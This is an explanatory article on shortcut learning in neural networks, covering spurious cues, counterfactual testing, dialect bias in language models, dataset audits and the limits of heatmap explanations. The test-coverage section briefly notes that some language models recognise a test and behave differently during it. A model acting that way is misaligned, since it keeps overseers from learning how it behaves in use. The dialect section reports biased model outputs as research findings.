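In their mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, a network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 60% of the time has a μ of 0.25. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue is just over five times as available. This figure is rough, because the derivation uses several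 approximations and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not much idea of its size.

The image experiments are easier to relate to practice. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than was justified by how well the background predicted the label. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds in misleading surroundings.

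Developers do not yet seem able to measure availability in advance, which would let them list the cues that a network is likely to pick up. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with the strength of the spurious correlation, so the two are hard to separate in practice. If the data contain several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later.

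### A proof for the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that, in one small problem, a model learns the shortcut first when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the standard training procedure, and it updates the model on one batch of examples at a time.

Each input in their problem is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a spurious cue that equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining numbers are random. The network has two layers and trains on new examples at every step.

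The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough network and large batches. It also requires an extreme correlation, in which λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. Under these conditions, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. This is still true after training that would have been long enough to learn XOR without the cue.

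Training goes through two main phases. At first the weights on the spurious cue grow exponentially, and soon the cue alone determines nearly every answer. The weights that detect XOR also grow, but from much smaller initial values. In the second phase the network "suppresses the signal feature" (XOR). SGD changes weights in proportion to the remaining error, and by now the network is confidently right on almost every example. The bound on how fast the XOR weights can grow contains the factor e^(−γ), where γ measures that confidence, so the bound shrinks as the weights on the spurious cue grow. Examples where the cue is wrong still push the network towards XOR, but they are too rare to have much effect.

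"Suppressed" therefore means learning has almost stopped. The first two numbers are still in every input, and the network could learn to combine them later. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this happen in simulations with a larger, fixed λ. After about 500 steps, some neurons (the network's individual units) began to detect XOR, and the network eventually classified both groups of examples correctly. Other neurons continued to detect the spurious cue.

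The full proof covers only the extreme case. For a fixed λ, there is an analysis of an idealised single neuron, whose XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 if 10% of examples contradict the spurious cue (λ = 0.1) and 0.09 if 1% do (λ = 0.01). Waterbirds is closer to the fixed-λ case than to the extreme one, since 5% of its training images contradict the background, and the ordinary network trained on it learned to use both bird and background. The theorem may be a better guide to datasets with almost no exceptions, such as the early COVID-19 collections, though the networks trained on those were far larger than the one in the proof.

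### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The cues in these examples all have names. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks also use patterns people can't perceive. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the change reverses a real pattern in the data that predicts the label, whereas many researchers had regarded such failures as quirks of the network. The paper calls patterns that predict the label but are this easy to reverse "non-robust features."

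The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose another category, say cat. They altered the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this throughout the training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

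| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, new category fixed for each original category | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. In the last row, if all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learned from their visible shape would call real dogs cats and be wrong on the test. The network could only have reached 43.7% by learning from the invisible changes, so these must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

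Other researchers have questioned how strange these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are connected to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features for learning good representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit these patterns from those that exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that some adversarial examples have other causes. These papers don't overturn the basic result that a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from changes that people can't see.

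A cue may therefore have no human name, so a developer's list of candidates such as "background", "watermark" and "hospital" could be incomplete however long it is. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on non-robust features. They think any remedy must include changing how developers train the model.

### Frequency shortcuts and model size

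Some patterns that are hard to see are easier to describe mathematically. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for small sets of frequencies that were enough for a network to recognise a category. They trained networks on ten ImageNet categories, removed one frequency at a time from the images and recorded how much the loss rose. They then tested each network on images with only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a category.

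ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras in these stripped-down images, and it called 12% of the other images zebras. The larger ResNet-50 seemed to rely less on the zebra frequencies, recognising 16% of zebras. But it recognised 54% of airliners from 5% of their frequencies, while ResNet-18 recognised 8% of them. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues concluded that a larger model doesn't necessarily avoid such shortcuts. Altering the training images didn't reliably prevent them either. When the researchers replaced the objects' textures to emphasise shape, the zebra shortcut disappeared but a new one appeared for Siamese cats.

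Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, later searched for combinations of frequencies instead of ranking frequencies one at a time. In ResNet-18 on the same ten categories, they found strong shortcuts for six, compared with two using the older method. One of the newly found shortcuts was for airliners, which the network recognised 88% of the time from the selected frequencies. The apparent difference between the small and large networks on airliners may therefore be partly due to the search method. The broader conclusion still held, because both convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet) and transformers (the type of network behind language models) had frequency shortcuts on the full set of 1,000 categories.

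These shortcuts helped models classify blurred or noisy photographs, which mostly keep an object's texture, but hurt on cartoons and paintings, which don't. One transformer had the most frequency shortcuts of the models tested, yet it correctly classified 57.7% of corrupted images, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same accuracy on uncorrupted images. The transformer apparently used other information as well.

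### What inspection could still reveal

These results limit what training data and accuracy figures can establish, but they do not imply that inspecting a trained network must fail. Many rules may fit the data, but training produces one network with fixed weights, and anyone who can run it can see its output for any input. In the bird example, testing the network on a long-billed bird on land and a short-billed bird on water is enough to identify which of the four rules it follows. How far heatmaps can be trusted and whether a network's internal workings have only one correct explanation are separate questions.

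*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained hundreds of small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could classify the training data perfectly by checking either that the brackets nest correctly or that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. These rules give different answers for a string like "())(", which has equal numbers of each but doesn't nest correctly. All the models did perfectly on data like their training set, but on strings where the rules conflict, some followed the first rule and others the second.

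The models' attention patterns, which record how much weight a transformer gives to each part of the input, predicted which rule a model would follow, even before the model had seen a string on which the rules conflicted. But when the researchers disabled these patterns, some models kept following the same rule, so the patterns were not always its cause. The researchers also knew in advance which two rules they were trying to tell apart.

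## Experiments that change the input

Developers can find out which of the two bracket rules a model follows by giving it the string "())(", without looking inside the network. They can make similar test cases for other models by editing ordinary inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers between two X-rays.

### Testing with counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes one cue in an input and leaves everything else as it was. A test based on such edits has four steps:

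1. Name the cue precisely enough that anyone can check whether an input has it. "Negative wording" is too vague, but "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*" will do.
2. Take an input that has the cue and make a copy without it, keeping the right answer the same.
3. Run the model on both versions and record its answers and scores.
4. Repeat this for a few hundred inputs and compare the two sets of outputs.

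Suppose a tester removes negation words from 400 sentence pairs. The model answers "contradiction" for 160 of the originals (40%) and 128 of the edited copies (32%). That difference might come from 40 pairs where the answer switched away from "contradiction" and 8 where it switched to it. If negation had no effect, both kinds of switch would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 40 to 8 would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

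Almost any change to the input can shift a model's output a little, so the tester also needs a comparison edit that alters the input about as much but leaves the cue in place. DeGrave and colleagues made this comparison by swapping random patches of the X-rays.

### UNMASK

Someone still has to name the cue, and in *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model do it. They studied BERT and RoBERTa after training both on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which negation words often indicate a contradiction. RoBERTa is a 2019 model with the same basic design as BERT but more training.

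GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read 5,000 of the training pairs in small batches, without their labels. It suggested 625 patterns that recurred but weren't logically necessary for the task, and wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code, and 172 patterns remained after the faulty and duplicate ones were removed.

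Ravuru and Srivastava then used odds ratios to test whether each pattern was associated with a label. For example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if its second sentence contains a negation word. To pass, a pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both in one part of the sample and in a part held back for checking. The researchers kept ten of the patterns that passed, scoring each on the strength of its association with the label, how many of the label's examples it covered and how often it indicated the label correctly.

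Up to this point BERT and RoBERTa had played no role, so the ten patterns described only the data. To see whether a model relied on them, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples where the cue and the label disagree, such as pairs with a negation word that are not contradictions. The test compares two proportions:

- r₁ is how often the model wrongly answers "contradiction" when the cue is present.
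- r₀ is how often it does so when the cue is absent.

With n₁ and n₀ examples in the two groups and an overall rate of r, the test statistic is

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

For example, if the model wrongly answers "contradiction" for 30 of 200 pairs with the cue (15%) and 80 of 1,000 without it (8%), z is 3.1. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 1,000 tests. All ten cues passed this screen on both models.

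Passing doesn't prove that the cue causes the errors, because sentences with negation words may differ from other sentences in further ways. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove the cue without changing how the two sentences relate. The code confirmed that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the relation was intact. They counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Nine of the ten cues met this standard on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. Five of the ten are shown here:

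| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop in the label's probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | yes | yes |
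| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | not shown | not shown |

The cue in the last row has the strongest association with its label, yet neither model met the standard for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, and RoBERTa's results for other cues support it, but this cue is a weak example because the test had only 27 usable pairs, compared with 421 for negation words. The average drop was about as large as for negation, and the researchers calculated that a test that small would detect an effect of the size they measured only about a third of the time.

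Retraining gave some independent support for the confirmed cues. Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues to retrain BERT and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words often suggest the wrong answer. The most successful method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried film reviews, where the pipeline suggested words such as "superb" and "terrible" as cues. Removing these words barely changed BERT's output, and none of the 13 cues with enough examples to test counted as used. They expected this, since such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. But the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so they left other evidence of it in the text. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still use them whenever they occur.

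The opposite problem arose with CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so developers may want the confirmed dependence. More worryingly, mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation also raised the probability of "toxic". Without seeing the human annotations, the pipeline found words for six of the eight identity groups marked in them, missing "male" and "female".

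In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right label and 98 had removed the cue. One full run on the sentence pairs cost about $10, so developers can afford such tests. However, GPT-4o often removed several cues from a text at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one cue contributed. The pipeline also can find only cues that can be written as a line of code, which excludes cues such as topic or style.

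### Dialect and language models

Developers can still test how a model responds to a writing style if people supply the edited versions. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into prompts such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" coming next. They also used unmatched tweets in both dialects, because real speakers' messages differ in content as well as grammar.

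The 12 models tested, the newest of which was a 2023 version of GPT-4, associated African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they preferred a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that dialect affects the output, but they don't show how often it would change a real decision, because no court decides cases this way.

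Translating a tweet changes its spelling and formality along with its dialect. Hofmann and colleagues therefore tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors. They concluded that a general penalty for non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results. They also tested eight features of African American English one by one, including "finna" for the immediate future and "ain't" as a negator. Each produced negative associations, though their strength varied widely.

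Asking the models directly would have given the wrong impression. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group, but all negative when only the dialect indicated race. Both models had been trained using human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. A comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which hadn't, suggested that this training improved the associations with the named group but left those with the dialect about the same.

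*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same tweets on three newer models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated tweets one at a time, the standard English versions again scored better on positive traits, but the size of the gap varied by trait. The average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulate", a moderate effect, and below 0.2 for "determined".

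The gaps mostly grew when a model saw both versions together. They were 52% larger on average for DeepSeek-V3, but additional LLaMA models did not consistently show the increase. Kondapally and colleagues argue that comparing the versions side by side is closer to how an employer would use a model to rank candidates. The comparison is still somewhat artificial, because the two texts differ almost only in dialect, while real candidates' messages would also differ in content.

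Averages can hide effects on individual tweets. If a model rates half the African American English tweets one point higher than their translations and the other half one point lower, the average gap is zero even though every rating has changed. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction. Random variation in a model's answers makes this second average positive even when dialect has no effect, so they reduced the variation by asking each question five times and taking the most common answer.

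These results show that the problem persisted in models newer than those in the original study, but the three newer models all date from 2024, so the results don't settle how the leading models of late 2026 behave. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the finding holds across model families and prompts. It also warns that attempts to remove the bias can shift it elsewhere. When Kondapally and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to rate both versions of a tweet equally, the gap shrank for about half the traits and widened for others.

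### Edited X-rays

Changing one thing in an X-ray is harder than removing a word from a text because it requires software that can generate a realistic image. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that adds signs of a disease to an existing chest X-ray from a written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". They wanted to know whether models that detect several diseases use one disease as a cue for another. A model might do this if it learned that patients with one visible problem tend to have others.

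A radiologist and a trainee reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic, although Cooke and colleagues included no real X-rays for comparison. Six diseases appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. Emphysema and small lung nodules appeared less reliably, so the researchers dropped them.

They then took X-rays without any reported disease, made six versions of each, adding a different disease to each version, and ran four existing models on them. In every model, adding one disease also changed the scores for the others. Ark+, a general-purpose X-ray model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

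However, the edits often changed two things at once. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to gain only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those given other diseases. If a model's score for an enlarged heart rises after someone adds a lung mass, the model may have detected an enlarged heart that the editing tool drew. An added enlarged heart can't easily explain why the score for a hernia rose too.

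Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may also leave traces that radiologists can't see. Two of the four models tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever disease the researchers had added, which might be a reaction to the editing itself. The test sets contained original X-rays and versions with added diseases, but no X-rays that had gone through the tool without gaining a disease. Such images would help show whether the models were reacting to the editing or to the added diseases.

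Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its scores for diseases that weren't present rose much less after an edit, and it detected five of the six diseases better at outside hospitals. But this training introduced a new shortcut. Each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to miss a second disease when one was already visible.

### Auditing data before training

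Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they have a model to test. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that gives two scores to every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph.

Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Drenkow and colleagues measure it as the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), where A is the attribute and Y the label, adjusted for chance and scaled so that 1 means the attribute determines the label. Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. To measure it for skin photographs, Drenkow and colleagues trained separate networks on the cancerous and harmless cases, because a network trained on both could have recognised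 cancer and used that to guess the attribute.

The skin dataset, ISIC 2019, has 25,331 images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size posed the greatest risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic took the picture. The researchers had shrunk every image to the same size, but a network could still predict the original height. To test whether a utility as small as 0.05 matters, they added an artificial mark with similar utility to the training images, then reversed its meaning in the test images. The resulting models' AUC fell by about 0.2.

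In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, gives an example. Images from a cancer clinic often include a ruler, because doctors use one to track a tumour's growth, while images from a general clinic don't. A model trained on both may learn to treat the ruler as evidence of cancer, which won't help it assess a photograph someone takes with a phone.

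An audit like this shows that a cue could help a model, but not that any model uses it. The networks that G-AUDIT trains predict the attribute, whereas the developers' model will predict the disease. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same sentence pairs, but RoBERTa did not use three cues that BERT used. A high-scoring attribute may also be legitimate. Age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to medical experts to decide which attributes are acceptable.

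Some evidence suggests that the scores predict what models learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reports that in a comparison with hundreds of trained networks, the method reliably identified almost invisible artefacts that had biased models. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a more direct check, in which researchers change the correlation in the training data and train new models. In a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 3 years older than those without it. The researchers dropped some patients to widen the gap to 11 years, and models trained on the remaining data encoded age more strongly. This check shows how a training procedure responds to a correlation, but each test requires new models, which may differ from the one a hospital already has.

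G-AUDIT also covers only attributes that somebody recorded. The detector networks in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* partly avoid this limit by detecting a property directly in the image, but someone still has to think of the property and build a detector for it.

### How much a test can cover

Even when testers have a good list of cues, they can't try every combination. Twenty yes-or-no cues have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. Systems such as CHIVE, which edits prompts automatically, make it practical to run more tests, but each additional cue doubles the number of combinations.

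Testers therefore usually change one cue at a time, which takes 20 edits per input for 20 cues. Testing every pair of cues takes another 190. These tests are enough if the effects roughly add up, as they did for the four cues that Alavi planted in pictures of cats and dogs. They can miss a cue that matters only when several others are present.

Random testing can put an upper limit on a model's error rate. Suppose a model makes no serious errors in 3,000 randomly chosen trials. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The upper limit is therefore about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would make about 1,000 serious errors a day.

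The same calculation shows which combinations random tests are likely to miss. Suppose each of the 20 cues is present in half the trials, independently of the others. An error that requires ten of them to have particular values would occur about once in 1,024 trials, so 3,000 trials would miss it about 5% of the time. If the error required particular values for all 20, the same number of trials would miss it 99.7% of the time.

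These figures also apply only if the trials resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Those inputs may differ from the trials when a hospital buys new scanners, or when users of a chatbot deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case more trials of the same kind won't show how they behave in use.

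### Judging a model by its outcomes

Some people would argue that none of this matters much if the model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. For medical AI, the equivalent evidence comes from a randomised trial, which assigns people to the new procedure by chance.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

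Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have been alike in age, breast density and everything else, including factors that nobody measured. The higher detection rate is therefore very likely due to the AI-supported procedure. Counterfactual edits can't show this. If the network uses some unintended cue, the cue did not cancel out the benefit under the trial's conditions. That matters more than a list of cues to a health service deciding whether to adopt the same procedure for similar women.

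The trial doesn't show which cues the network used. It tested radiologists and software together, so the radiologists may have corrected some of the network's mistakes. A network that relied partly on traces of the scanner could have produced the same detection rates and still do worse at a hospital with other scanners. Results for a small group of women could also be worse than the average over all 106,000.

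A trial also needs an outcome that people can measure and agree on. For most of the women, doctors eventually learn whether they had cancer. An employer who uses a language model to rank applicants rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, so a penalty for dialect could persist without a visible drop in performance. Comparing the model's ratings of the same application in two dialects would reveal the penalty directly.

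## Tests of heatmaps and other explanations on planted shortcuts

Heatmaps, unlike counterfactual edits, don't seem to require a list of suspected cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to find the tag on the horse pictures, but such successes can't show how often heatmaps miss a cue or mark one that the network ignores. To measure this, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, check that the network has learned it, and see whether someone could have discovered it from the explanation.

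### How feature attribution works

Most heatmaps come from feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The methods that matter most here work as follows:

- A gradient map shows how much the score for a class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many copies of the picture with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while calculating the gradient backwards through the layers.
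- Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network, where the activations form small grids that roughly correspond to regions of the picture. It weights each grid by its effect on the class score and adds the grids up into a coarse map.
- Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, such as a black picture. It turns the baseline into the input in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way.
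- SHAP uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

These scores don't all mean the same thing. For a model that computes 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient scores are always 3 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives scores of 3 and 2, which add up to the output of 5.

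### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. A second test compared heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

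Heatmaps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or its training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review. A heatmap that outlines a bird just as clearly when the weights are random can't be evidence that the network learned to recognise birds. People may find it convincing because it marks the edges of the object they were already looking at.

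*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of this test depends on the task, so it reveals less about the method itself. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the relevant object, and the heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. An ordinary photograph of one object may contain little else for a heatmap to mark, so a trained and an untrained network can produce similar maps for different reasons. Failing the 2018 test is therefore a reason for caution when using a method on that kind of picture, but it doesn't prove the method useless on others.

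### Suspected and unsuspected cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether explanations reveal shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked every picture of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

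To check that a network had learned the planted cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. If more than 85% switched, they treated the network as relying on the cue. They treated it as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

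| Method | Network that uses the tag, compared with an ideal map marking only the tag | Normal network, compared with the same ideal map | The two networks compared on X-rays without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the picture and the network used it, all four methods marked it reasonably well, but they also tended to mark it when the network did not use it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag.

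The last column represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to inspect X-rays without it. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's heatmaps looked much like the normal network's. The other methods' heatmaps differed more between the two networks, but a developer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the X-ray. The blurred background was hard to detect with any method, even for someone looking for it.

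Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. When the researchers tested for the planted cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the medically relevant concepts, the results for the faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. The user had to know the cue for this method too, because they had to choose a test picture that contained it.

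They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one kind of explanation. The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
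|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who saw TCAV results and had been told what to look for rejected the classifier. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training pictures also gave the normal classifier a 3.

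Heatmaps are therefore more useful for supporting a developer's suspicion about a shortcut than for finding a shortcut nobody suspected. To confirm that a network uses a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps for pictures that contain the cue and for the class it is supposed to indicate. Lapuschkin and colleagues happened to meet these conditions, because the tag was visible and appeared in many of the horse pictures. A developer who suspects a tag can also paste it into pictures and see whether the network's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to determine which networks used the cue, and it gives stronger evidence than any of the heatmaps.

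Looking at heatmaps one by one is even less promising for cues that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes ranking the regions of medical images by their attribution scores and looking for correlations between the rankings across a dataset. With this method, no one has to recognise the cue in a single picture, though someone still has to investigate any suspicious region.

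### A limit on complete and linear methods

Better heatmaps may not solve the problem, because the scores lack some of the information a developer wants. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, with two properties that many people consider desirable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model.

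Suppose that a model has one input feature, x, and that the baseline is 0. Compare two possible models at x = 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since x is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole difference, which is 1 in both models. But increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. The attribution depends only on the two endpoints, so it doesn't show that g peaks at x = 0.75 and is already falling at x = 1.

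Someone who sees only the attribution has to treat f and g alike. If they guess "the output will rise" 70% of the time when the attribution is 1, they will be right about f 70% of the time and wrong about g 70% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this more generally for inputs with many features. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature and how its output responds to a small change. For example, x − x² is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x receives an attribution of 0 even though the output depends on x in between.

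The problem also affects yes-or-no cues. Suppose one network answers "waterbird" if it detects either a long bill or water, and another requires both. For a long-billed bird on water, with a short-billed bird on land as the baseline, SHAP gives the bill and the water half the credit each in both networks. But removing the water changes only the second network's answer.

The theorem concerns what can happen across all the models in a flexible class, so it does not show that integrated gradients or SHAP is uninformative about every network that training produces. If developers know that a model is linear, they can work out its behaviour from the attributions. For small enough changes to the input, they can use the ordinary gradient, which is 1 for f and −1 for g at x = 1. The gradient is less useful for larger changes. If developers extended the slope of g in a straight line, they would expect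 lowering x from 1 to 0.5 to raise the output to 1.5, but g(0.5) is still 1.

The most reliable remedy is to choose a specific question about the model and answer it by running the model repeatedly. Evaluating f and g at 1 and 1.1 shows which one rises. Bilodeau and colleagues found that such direct tests can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. Testing a model on images this way takes much more work and requires deciding which changes to try, but the results show how the model actually behaves.

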